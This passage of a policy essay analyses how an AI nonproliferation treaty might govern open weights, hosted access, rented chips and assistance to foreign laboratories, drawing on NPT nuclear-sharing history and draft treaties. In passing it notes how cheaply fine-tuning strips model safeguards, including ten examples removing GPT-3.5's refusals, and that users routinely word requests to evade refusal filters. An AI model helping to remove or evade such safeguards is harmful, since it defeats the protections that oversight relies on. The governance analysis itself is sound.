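The limit has gaps. Articles II and IV apply it to each run and do not specify whether successive runs on one model count together. A hidden project using 16 H100s, the largest group of chips allowed outside monitored facilities, could exceed the limit of 10^23 FLOP after about 73 days. Removing guardrails takes far less computation. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of harmful examples would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the monitoring threshold.

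The concession also covers stronger models as time passes. Scher and colleagues based their assessment on the models of August 2025, when GPT-5 had the best score in Epoch AI's data, 150.0. Eight months later Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download, scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error. An agreement signed in 2027 would have to leave in use whatever weights developers had published by then.

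The MIRI draft relies on keeping models weak if they are trained after the agreement. Its articles on training and research do not forbid a developer from publishing the weights of an approved model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP.

### Four ways to write the rule

The simplest rule bans publication of models above a training compute threshold. Its effect depends heavily on where the threshold is set. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed every open model in the table that has a compute estimate, while a limit of 10^24 would have blocked them all. Developers would also have a reason to build the most capable model they could just under the limit, and better training methods would make such models more capable.

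Under prior review, the developer would submit the weights to independent testers and publish them only if the results were acceptable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a voluntary version for the United States, in which companies that agreed to regular open releases after independent risk evaluations would receive antitrust protection when they cooperated on security. Under any such system, the testers should try to remove the model's guardrails before measuring what it can do, because some users will try to. Even then, a review can miss abilities that nobody thought to test.

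A third rule would delay publication, for example until a model had been available as a hosted service for a year. During that time the developer could watch for misuse, and software companies could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their products. Delay therefore suits cyber risks, but it would help much less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences take longer to prepare.

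The last option exempts a model that is no stronger than those already public, as the 2025 American rule did. Banning such a release would add little safety. But each new release, even one by a non-party, would loosen the exemption. For example, once Kimi K2.6 was public, OpenAI could have published GPT-5 under an exemption based on ECI scores. Two models with the same overall score may also differ greatly in biology, so models should be compared separately on each dangerous ability.

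A combination of these rules would probably work better than any one of them. Developers could publish the weights of small models without review, larger models could go through review, and the exemption could apply only where testers had compared the dangerous abilities directly. This would cost more to run than a plain ban, and parties would have to trust the testers.

### Objections and replies

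One objection is that publishing weights is a form of expression. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether American law treats weights as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Signing a treaty would not let the United States avoid the question, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Supporters of a ban can reply that weights operate a machine and that few people read them to learn an idea. But the same is partly true of software, and American courts have sometimes treated source code as speech. Review before publication would be easier to defend if it had published criteria, a short deadline and a right to go to court.

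Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, and hosted access usually doesn't provide them. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that open models make it possible to find solutions that would be too costly or impossible to find with closed ones. A treaty could preserve some of this work by letting approved researchers use the weights on secure computers. Giving them copies would be riskier. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

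A ban would also remove a source of price competition at the top of the market. The Manhattan Institute explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, so rival hosts push the price towards the cost of computing. The institute also fears that Chinese developers will dominate open-weight AI if American ones don't publish. A treaty that bound both countries would address this concern, since neither country's companies could gain by publishing what the other's could not. It would not restore the lost price competition, though delayed release would bring some back through older models.

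The objection about power applies to governments as well as companies. If only a few developers may hold the best weights, everyone else depends on their permission, and governments can pressure those developers. According to the Cato Institute, a senior official said the American administration would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". A foreign hospital or newspaper that runs its own copy of a model is safer from such pressure than one that rents access.

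Publication spreads power less evenly than this suggests, because a company with 100,000 chips can do far more with a public model than a hospital with eight. It also gives the model to people who want to cause harm. Someone who mainly fears an attack by a small group will accept more concentration of power to prevent it, but people who mainly fear abuse by governments will want capable models to stay public. A treaty could offer these people guaranteed hosted access and independent appeals against being cut off, but these protections would last only as long as the governments and companies in charge respected them.

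## Hosted models and control without transfer

If a model counts as transferred only when the recipient can run it without the sender's continuing consent, a developer that offers hosted access has not transferred it. But Article I of the NPT also bans the transfer of control over nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty with the same wording would need to specify how much power over a model amounts to control. Parties to the NPT have disputed a similar question for decades, because the United States keeps nuclear bombs in allied countries whose pilots train to drop them.

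### American bombs on allied soil

The first American nuclear weapons arrived in Europe in September 1954. In December 1957, shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, NATO leaders agreed to stockpile warheads there for use in a war. Under this plan, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), the United States kept custody and control of the weapons, and its president held sole authority over them.

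According to *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017), in a war the US president would release the warheads to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American. Crews could then arm the allies' aircraft, artillery and missiles with them, and from that point the weapons would be under NATO's control. Alberque worked for NATO when he wrote the paper but published it in a personal capacity.

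The system still exists on a smaller scale. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* lists Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as the hosts. Their forces train to handle and use the bombs, and NATO policy allows them to do so in a conflict with authorisation.

NATO states on the same web page that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of these weapons and that the allies retain "political control" of all aspects of nuclear decision-making. The first is the power to release a bomb, and the second is a say in policy. An AI treaty that used "control" without defining it would be just as ambiguous, because a government might help write the rules for a model that only a company could switch on.

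In December 1960 the United States also proposed a more ambitious form of sharing called the Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet that several allies would have owned and crewed together. No ship could have fired a missile without the president's order, so the United States would have had the same veto as it had over the bombs stored on land, but the allies would have shared ownership of the warheads. The United States stopped promoting the idea in December 1964, and West Germany gave it up in September 1966. In December 1966 NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies discuss nuclear policy without owning any warheads.

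### What the negotiators left out of Article I

American and Soviet diplomats wrote most of Articles I and II during a week of talks in New York in September 1966. The Soviets had wanted to ban "participation in" nuclear arrangements, "access" to nuclear weapons, training in their use and their "emplacement" on allied territory. According to Alberque, they dropped all of these demands in return for a ban on transfers through a group of states, which ruled out the Multilateral Force. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, accepted that the treaty would cover warheads but not the aircraft that carry them. Both sides also agreed that it would not cover control of the weapons during a general war.

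A drafter who wanted to cover hosted models would need the words that the Soviet Union gave up. A customer of a hosted model gets access to it, and a developer that installs a copy in a foreign data centre emplaces it there. A treaty that copied the final text of Article I would leave out both access and emplacement, even if its drafters did not want to protect anything like NATO's arrangements.

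The United States had deliberately protected those arrangements. Johnson (1966) reported in a July memorandum, *Comments on the Proposed Revision of the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, that the defence secretary, the military chiefs and the head of the CIA accepted a revised draft on the understanding that existing nuclear arrangements would not have to change. West Germany wanted more certainty, and in January 1967 its diplomats put twelve detailed questions to the American negotiator William Foster. Foster took the position that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, according to the record of the meeting published by the National Security Archive.

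Foster's government reduced the twelve questions to four and wrote an answer to each. The final version, dated 28 April 1967, made these points:

- The treaty bans the transfer of bombs and warheads, but not of the aircraft or missiles that deliver them.
- Allies may consult and plan together on nuclear defence if this does not lead to a transfer of weapons or of control over them.
- The United States may deploy its weapons in allied countries, because this involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". From then on, the treaty "would no longer be controlling".
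- A future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of one of its member states.

Foster gave the answers to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, on the same day. Roshchin took them without comment, and the Soviet delegation did not raise the subject in the negotiations again, as the Americans had hoped. National Security Archive's *Questions Most Likely to be Asked* (1967), a briefing paper from March of that year, stated that the Soviets understood the American interpretations but could not be expected to endorse them in public. *Negotiations on Articles I and II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian account, reports that Moscow still thought nuclear sharing broke at least the spirit of the treaty, but muted its criticism.

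The Soviet silence is good evidence that Moscow knew what it was accepting, but weaker evidence that other governments did. More than 50 countries had signed the treaty eight days before the four answers became public on 9 July 1968, during congressional hearings on ratification. Their governments could have read about the bombs in the newspapers, since American officials had discussed the arrangements openly for years, but they had not necessarily seen the argument that the treaty would stop applying in a war.

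### The dispute over nuclear sharing

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has urged NPT parties at successive review conferences to refrain from nuclear sharing under any security arrangement. The treaty's wording gives this position some support, because Articles I and II contain no exception for war. If the United States handed Germany a bomb on the first day of a war, it would be transferring a nuclear weapon to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and Germany would be receiving one. The claim that the treaty would no longer apply at that point comes from the American answers of 1967. Opponents of sharing also object that allied pilots train in peacetime for an act the treaty forbids.

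NATO (2026) repeated its reply in April, just before the latest review conference. It pointed out that the arrangements were already in place when the treaty entered into force in 1970 and when the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. An earlier fact sheet by NATO (2024) claims that all parties had long accepted them, including Russia until 2015. The dates are right, and a government that joined the treaty in the 1990s can hardly claim that it did not know about the bombs. But "accepted" is too strong for states that have complained about the practice for years.

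At the 2015 Review Conference, Russia accused the United States and its allies of violating both articles by training allied servicemen to use nuclear weapons and including them in nuclear planning. Russia later made a similar arrangement with Belarus, a non-nuclear-weapon state. In March 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons there and had already helped adapt Belarusian aircraft to carry them. In May the two countries' defence ministers signed an agreement that left Russia in control of the weapons and any decision to use them. In June Putin said that the first warheads had arrived.

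Putin defended the plan by saying that the United States had done the same for decades. That is a fair description, but it contradicts what Russia argued in 2015, because Russia has trained Belarusian crews too. NATO governments can condemn the deployment as dangerous, but their own reading of Article I makes it hard to call it illegal. If American custody in peacetime makes the bombs in Germany lawful, as the Belarusian research group Minsk Dialogue (2023) accepts, then Russian custody should make the warheads in Belarus lawful too.

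The 2026 Review Conference made no joint finding on whether nuclear sharing is lawful, because the parties could not agree on a final document. It ended on 22 May after four weeks, the third such failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue. Nuclear sharing did come up, and according to 72news, a Russian regional news site, Russia's foreign ministry complained afterwards that European countries had tried to justify their part in it.

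NPT parties have met about every five years since 1975 and still disagree about what "control" means, so drafters of an AI treaty shouldn't expect later conferences to define it.

### Six powers over a model

Control over a model consists of at least six powers, which different people can have: holding the weights, holding the keys that decrypt them, running the model, setting the safeguards that make it refuse certain requests, fine-tuning it, and switching it off. The table shows who has each power in four arrangements.

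| Power | Ordinary hosted access | Fine-tuning through an interface | Encrypted weights in a data centre abroad | Isolated copy run by an allied government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Developer | Developer | Developer; the host state could seize only the encrypted file | Ally |
| Holding the decryption keys | Developer | Developer | Developer | Ally |
| Running the model | Developer, on tasks the customer chooses | Developer, on tasks the customer chooses | Developer, on machines within the host state's reach | Ally |
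| Setting the safeguards | Developer | Developer, but the customer's training can weaken them | Developer | Ally |
| Fine-tuning | Developer | Customer chooses the examples; developer does the training | Developer | Ally |
| Switching it off | Developer | Developer | Developer or host state | Ally, unless the copy needs renewal codes |

With ordinary hosted access, the developer keeps all six powers and the customer only chooses the tasks. The nearest nuclear equivalent is an ally that may ask the United States to use a nuclear weapon on its behalf. The NPT does not forbid such requests, and many countries rely on an American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons. However, a president would think hard about each request, whereas a model provider receives millions a day and leaves most refusals to software. Users regularly find wordings that get past this software. The provider's power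 to refuse is therefore real but unreliable, and a treaty that relied on it would need a standard for how well the refusals must work.

Fine-tuning through an interface gives the customer some of the developer's power over what a model will do, without giving it access to the weights. The customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer then uses the altered version over the network. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten examples, at a training cost of less than 20 cents. Providers can make this harder by screening the examples and testing the result, but harmless-looking examples can also weaken safeguards.

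Suppose next that an American developer stores encrypted weights in a data centre in the Gulf and keeps the keys at home. American nuclear bombs stored in Europe have similarly had coded locks since the 1960s, so that a thief or a host government could not easily set one off. The host state can cut the power or seize the machines, but seizure should give it only an unreadable file. The model can run there only while both the developer and the host state allow it.

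Model weights in a foreign data centre are less well protected than American nuclear bombs stationed abroad. American troops guard the bombs, while local staff usually maintain the data centre. The computer also has to decrypt the weights whenever the model runs, whereas a bomb stays locked until somebody intends to use it. Some chips can decrypt data inside protected memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have repeatedly broken such protections, so a determined government might do the same.

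A contract can also shift control without a transfer. A host government that builds its hospitals and ministries around a foreign model will want a guarantee that the service won't stop. If the developer gives up its right to switch the model off, it has handed over one of the six powers, even though it still has the weights and the keys. A promise to keep the service 99.9 per cent available is ordinary business, but an irrevocable promise would leave the developer with no right to stop the model even after discovering that the host was misusing it.

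An allied defence ministry may refuse all of these arrangements because it doesn't want a foreign company to read its requests. It may prefer a copy of the model on its own machines, cut off from the internet. That copy would give the ministry every power listed in the table, so sending it is a transfer by any reasonable definition. A rule modelled on Article I would forbid this transfer even between close allies. A rule that only barred transfers to non-parties would allow it if the ally had joined the treaty.

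As a compromise, drafters could have the developer supply sealed machines that stop working after, say, 30 days unless a courier brings a new code. The developer could then end the service without seeing the ministry's requests. But it would not know what the ministry was using the model for, so it would have little basis for deciding when to withhold the code. The seal would also have to withstand tampering by a government that had the machines in its own building.

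### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A US bomb stored in Germany may deter an attack on the country, but the German air force can do nothing else with it unless war breaks out. A hosted model's customer can use it every day to write software, analyse intelligence or search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks, while the developer keeps the weights, the keys and the ability to shut it off. Both sides could therefore comply with a clause against transferring control while the customer used most of the model's capabilities.

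A government can use a hosted model on a very large scale. Generating one token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100 chip, 10^15 operations a second, one chip could produce at most 5,000 tokens a second. Real services are slower because the chips spend much of their time moving data. Even at a tenth of that speed, a government with a contract for 1,000 chips would get about 43 billion tokens a day. It could use some of that output to train its own model (distillation).

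The wartime exception also fits AI badly. Suppose an alliance agreed that the developer would hand over the decryption keys for its model weights if war broke out, just as the president would release bombs to NATO. Any bombs the ally didn't use could go back into American custody after the war. But weights aren't used up, and there is no reliable way to return them, so one short crisis could turn hosted access into permanent possession. An AI treaty should state that its ban on transfer continues in wartime, or governments may cite the American answers of 1967 as a precedent for saying that it does not.

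Yet sharing can also reduce countries' demand for their own weapons, and NATO claims that its arrangements have been key in preventing proliferation. NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT*, a collection of archive documents, includes a November 1964 speech by the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka. He told his party's central committee that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had thought the Multilateral Force might help to keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear forces. Gomułka disagreed, and the Soviet Union continued to oppose the force.

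Scher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI when they propose rewarding countries that join their agreement with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country that can use an excellent model cheaply has less reason to spend billions on training one. But the offer only works for governments that trust the supplier. France tested its first bomb in 1960, when American warheads were already in Europe, because its leaders did not want to depend on a decision in Washington. A government that fears losing access to a hosted model may build its own.

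### Rented chips

Renting out chips gives away far more control than hosting a model. The customer brings its own weights, holds the keys, chooses any safeguards and can train whatever it likes. Of the six powers, the chip owner keeps only the power to shut off access. Encryption reduces the owner's control further, because the protected memory that hides a developer's weights from a host state can also hide a customer's training run from the chip owner. A treaty that put both services under one heading, such as "remote access", would restrict either hosted models too much or rented chips too little.

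The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the MIRI draft would both let non-parties rent monitored chips in member states. The notes to the first draft allow for cutting non-parties off from rented chips or hosted models "if need be", but neither draft includes such a ban.

A treaty can reasonably omit restrictions on renting chips to laboratories from non-parties. Inspectors can monitor a laboratory that rents chips in a member state, and the laboratory loses access if it breaks the rules. Neither constraint applies to a laboratory with its own chips in a non-party. But renting also gives a country a large benefit of membership without any of the duties, and the country would gain a great deal if monitoring failed even once.

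Cutting non-parties off from hosted models would achieve less as long as developers keep publishing weights, because a country that loses access to the best closed models can run open ones that trail them by some months. If the treaty also restricted publication, the ban would have a larger effect but do more harm, since schools and hospitals in non-parties would lose the same services as weapons laboratories.

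### American bills on remote access

The United States has been debating how to apply its export laws to rented chips. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. A Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy the best American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security had "no authority to require a license" for such rentals.

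The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau that authority. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would let the government extend export controls to the remote use of American goods, software or technology. The bill's test, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, is whether the use of an item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

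IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version, S. 3519, should define cloud infrastructure services more broadly. The legislation was still moving through Congress on 30 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

The House bill could matter for hosted models as well as chips, because it covers software and technology. If the bureau one day classified a model's weights as a controlled item, using that model over a network might count as remote access to it. This is only a possibility, since the United States enforces no export control specifically on weights, and the debate in Congress has been about chips. But the bill shows that a legislature can regulate access directly, without stretching the word "export" to cover it. A treaty could deal with hosted models in the same way:

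> A person has control over a covered model if that person can run it, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the holder cannot refuse or stop the use. An irrevocable promise to keep a service running gives the recipient control. No Party shall give such control to a non-party or to anyone in a non-party's jurisdiction, in peace or in war, or permit anyone in its own jurisdiction to do so. Each Party shall keep the hosted access that its companies provide to non-parties within the amounts in Annex B.

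The last sentence has no counterpart in the NPT. It restores the ban on "access" that the Soviet Union gave up in 1966, but as a limit on quantity. Providers already measure use for billing, so they could report it without much extra work. Parties that wanted to cut non-parties off completely could set the amounts at zero.

Enforcement would be difficult because customers can lie about who they are. A company in a member state could buy access and resell it across the border, and one buyer can spread its use over thousands of accounts. Identity checks for large customers would catch some of this, since 43 billion tokens a day is hard to hide. A small group that needed a model for only a few days of weapons work would use far less, so a volume limit would probably miss it.

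## What counts as assistance

A laboratory that can't get a copy of a frontier model, or control over one, can still get help building its own. The second half of Article I of the NPT covers this kind of help for nuclear weapons. Nuclear-weapon states promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" non-nuclear-weapon states to make or acquire them. The help may consist only of knowledge. Export-control officials use the term "intangible technology transfer" for passing on controlled know-how by speech, teaching, email or download.

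Know-how is more useful in AI than in bomb-making, because an engineer who learns a better training method may already have the chips and data to use it. A ban on assistance would therefore matter more in an AI treaty than it does in the NPT, and it would affect many people who teach, publish or write software for a living.

### What the helper must know or intend

The NPT does not define assistance, so it is unclear whether a state breaches Article I if it helps a weapons programme unknowingly. Suppose a nuclear-weapon state sells vacuum pumps to a foreign university, which installs them in a secret enrichment plant. If knowledge did not matter, any sale could turn out to be a breach. But if a breach required a wish to spread nuclear weapons, a seller who knew about the plant and cared only about the money would not be in breach.

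The most detailed evidence on what counts as assistance comes from the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone "in any way" to do what it bans. *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, a briefing note by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that Sweden proposed adding the word "intentionally" and other states did not accept it. The ICRC concludes that either purpose or knowledge is enough for a breach. A state has knowledge if it is reasonably certain that its conduct could contribute significantly to a banned activity. Others can infer this knowledge from the facts, for instance when a state supplies enriched uranium to a country with an active weapons programme.

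The record is not entirely consistent, however. Austria suggested during the negotiations that assistance meant knowingly helping, but later described it as measures taken "with the object and purpose of actively supporting" banned activities. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks, so the talks are weak evidence of what the nuclear-weapon states promised under the NPT.

General international law has a similar rule. The International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts, set it out in Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which it adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. The aid need not be essential, but it must contribute significantly to the act.

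The commission's commentary made the required mental state less clear. Where aid may have facilitated human rights abuses, the commission wrote, one must examine whether the aiding state "was aware of and intended to facilitate" the wrongful conduct. The Nuhanovic Foundation, which works on reparations for war victims, therefore lists intention as a separate requirement. The ICRC reports that most authorities accept knowledge alone. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) set an even lower standard, requiring only that a state "should have known".

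Governments have had disputes of this kind. Moynihan (2016) mentions states that let invading forces use their airspace or territory in the 2003 Iraq war, and others that helped the United States with drone strikes or the rendition of terrorist suspects.

The choice of standard would matter just as much for AI. Suppose an engineer advises a foreign laboratory on speeding up its training runs, and the laboratory uses the advice to train a model the treaty bans.

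| Standard | When the engineer is in breach | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wanted the laboratory to build the banned model | Excuses people who help for money |
| Knowledge | She was reasonably certain that it was building one | Rewards people who avoid asking questions |
| Should have known | A careful engineer would have noticed the signs | Makes helpers investigate their clients |
| No mental element | She gave the advice | Punishes innocent people |

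Knowledge is the best standard for individuals, who can't be expected to investigate everyone they talk to. A stricter "should have known" test is reasonable for large companies, which have compliance staff and keep records of their customers.

Article 16 can't replace a ban on assistance in the treaty itself, because it applies only when the recipient state commits a wrongful act. A state that never joined an AI treaty would not breach it by training a forbidden model, so helping that state would not fall under Article 16. A treaty's own ban can cover such help and, on the ICRC's reading of the 2017 treaty, can apply before the recipient has done anything forbidden.

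Lawyers also disagree about whether a state assists a project merely by failing to stop it. The ICRC counts omissions as assistance, but Casey-Maslen (2018) argues in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* that "assist" does not mean "permit". This would matter for AI, where most of the help would come from companies and universities rather than governments.

### The right to peaceful technology

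Article IV of the NPT limits how broadly anyone can read the ban on assistance. The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* explains that the article recognises an existing right to nuclear energy, which states must exercise in conformity with Articles I and II and under Article III inspections. Article IV therefore does not protect secret programmes. The difficult cases are open, inspected programmes that teach skills a weapons programme could use. For example, an engineer who has learned to enrich uranium to 5 per cent for a power station knows most of what it takes to enrich it to 90 per cent for a bomb.

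How much help Article IV protects depends partly on what one thinks the treaty is for. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a reader has to choose whether fear of nuclear weapons spreading or fear of a superpower arms race should control the interpretation. A reader who mainly fears the spread of weapons will read "assist" broadly, but one who sees peaceful technology as compensation for states that gave up the bomb will be reluctant to let the ban interfere with it.

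The phrase "peaceful purposes" adds further uncertainty, because it may depend on the recipient's intentions. *What's Intent Got to Do with It?* (Jonas and Braunstein, 2018) examines this phrase. If intentions matter, a supplier has to judge what the recipient plans to do, which is harder than checking what it has built.

### How nuclear suppliers made the duty workable

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines control "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item on the group's lists, so the group did not have to define assistance in general. The information can take the form of documents or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Centrifuges are listed, so the controls cover instructions for building one but not a general lecture on rotating machinery. The guidelines also exempt basic scientific research, which aims mainly at new knowledge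 of fundamental principles rather than a practical goal.

The United States regulates help of this kind under Part 810, the US Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, which controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* lists covered activities that include producing heavy water, reprocessing spent fuel and transferring technology for equipment "especially designed or prepared" for the listed work. The rule does not cover uranium mining. The department has authorised in advance much ordinary reactor work in a list of approved countries. For other countries, and for sensitive work such as enrichment, an American engineer needs specific permission from the Secretary of Energy.

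Part 810 does not apply to publicly available information or the results of fundamental research. According to the National Law Review, the current rule excludes public information from its scope rather than giving general permission to transfer it. In what appears to be an older version, the US Department of Energy did not count as public any "technical embellishment, enhancement, explanation or interpretation" that was not itself public. Under that version, an engineer could hand over a published paper but might need permission to explain techniques the paper left out. The distinction is useful for AI, where papers often omit the practical details that make a method work at large scale.

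Know-how can also reach another country through foreign nationals who learn it in the United States. Part 810, like the general American export rules, therefore covers sharing it with them, unless they are permanent residents. Scher and colleagues suggest using this "deemed export" concept to contain restricted AI research. It would disrupt a laboratory where half the team held foreign passports, since an ordinary meeting might require a licence. The rule is useful only for research that a government allows some people to do but doesn't want others to learn, because a complete ban would already apply to citizens and foreigners alike.

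The suppliers' approach would work fairly well for chip-making, because a treaty could list the machines and control the know-how that goes with them. It would work less well for training methods, because the same method may serve both a small medical model and a frontier one, whereas a centrifuge manual is useful only to someone who has centrifuges or can build them.

Exempting fundamental research would also exempt many of the most important results. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper on machine translation. Other laboratories could use the transformer at once.

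### How much an idea is worth

Research matters to a treaty that limits training because better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it takes log *s* / log *g* years to fall by a factor of *s*. A tenfold reduction takes about 2.1 years with the annual factor of 3 that Scher and colleagues use, and about 1.3 years with a factor of 6.

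| Yearly reduction in the computation needed | Time to a tenfold saving | Time to a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The MIRI draft has two main limits: a developer could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone, and no new training could use more than 10^24 FLOP. With a hundredfold reduction in the compute needed for training, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would fall to the lower limit, and a developer could train it without telling anyone.

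The yearly rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues take theirs from Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly factor of about 1.8 to 5.3, so a factor of 6 is slightly above the range. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If they are right, hidden projects with few chips would benefit less than the table suggests.

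Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another idea that good would let the 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities do two years' work in about 100 days. Getting the same speed from hardware would take 99 more chips, or about $3 million at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give. Someone might explain the idea in an hour and could repeat the explanation to any number of laboratories.

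Most improvements are much smaller, which creates a problem for the ICRC's "significant contribution" test. If 114 papers each reduced the computation needed by 2 per cent, together they would reduce it tenfold, but no single author would have made a significant contribution. To stop this kind of progress, a treaty would have to restrict areas of research, as the MIRI draft does.

### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

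Article VIII first defines Restricted Research. It covers four areas:

- training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed;
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the limits on computation;
- advances in making AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

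A division of the coalition's technical body then classifies all such research as either Controlled or Banned. Governments must monitor Controlled Research and let the division review it, and they must prevent Banned Research. The draft has no test for deciding which research belongs in which class. The head of the technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

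Under paragraph 4, parties "must not assist, encourage, or share Banned Research". Its examples include paying for such research, hosting or supervising it, teaching or publishing it, supplying controlled tools or chips for it, and helping researchers collaborate on it. The list is much more specific than NPT Article I. Scher and colleagues made it so long so that nobody could escape the ban by splitting a project between countries. Their example is a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third.

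The paragraph still has two gaps. It applies only to Banned Research, so a university in a member state could help a laboratory in a non-party with Controlled Research, although no member government would be monitoring the work there. It also binds only "Parties", which are states. Article VIII requires each party to prevent Banned Research within its jurisdiction, but does not expressly require it to stop a private citizen from helping such research elsewhere. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes the duty more broadly, as making such help unlawful for "Parties and their persons". A drafter could write this broader duty into the treaty by requiring each party to forbid anyone in its jurisdiction, and its nationals abroad, from knowingly assisting Banned Research anywhere.

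The paragraph also doesn't require knowledge or intent, so a lecturer might break the rule by answering a stranger's question. Adding the word "knowingly" would fill this gap. The draft has no exemption for knowledge that was public before the agreement either. Teaching the transformer architecture is probably lawful, because the restrictions concern improvements, but the text should make this clear.

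Article VIII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has almost the same wording on assistance as the MIRI draft, but restricts much more research. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It could therefore restrict a design that let hospitals run an existing type of model on half as many chips. It could also restrict any research into forms of AI other than machine learning, such as programs that prove theorems with hand-written rules. The MIRI draft would restrict these projects only if they materially advanced towards superintelligence or undermined verification.

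Article VIII.2 of the MIRI draft resembles NPT Article IV. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This condition matters because useful methods often spread between fields. A robotics team that found a way to learn from video with much less compute could lose its protection if the method also advanced general capabilities. The book draft's Article VIII has no exception for research on specific applications.

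### Six hard cases

A conference paper that presents a banned training method is the easiest case under the MIRI draft, because publishing is on the list. The case would be less clear under a general ban on knowing assistance, since the author addresses everyone and may not know of any laboratory that will use the method. The best solution is to decide before publication whether the method is banned. If it is not, the author should not become liable later because a laboratory applied the paper in an unforeseen way.

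A doctoral supervisor who teaches machine learning from textbooks is not assisting a banned project, even if a student later joins one. Supervising a thesis on a banned subject does count as assistance, and the MIRI draft explicitly mentions supervision. Private advice falls between these cases. If a supervisor helps a former student fix a training run at a laboratory that the supervisor knows is breaking the treaty, that is assistance, even if each suggestion could have come from a textbook, because the supervisor is choosing the suggestions that solve the laboratory's problem.

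The maintainer of an open-source library for training models usually doesn't know who uses it, so keeping existing software in working order for the public should be lawful. A maintainer who fixes a fault at the request of a project they know is banned is knowingly helping it. Accepting a contribution that lets thousands of home computers train a large model together is a different issue, because the new code may itself be Banned Research, regardless of who asked for it.

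A country does not assist a foreign laboratory merely by letting a researcher emigrate, even though she takes her knowledge with her. International human rights law protects the right to leave any country, with exceptions for reasons such as national security. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development, so a few departures could matter. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants researchers to risk arrest if they do dangerous work in a non-party. A researcher who emigrates should be liable only if she does banned work after she arrives. A government that paid her to go would itself be assisting the laboratory.

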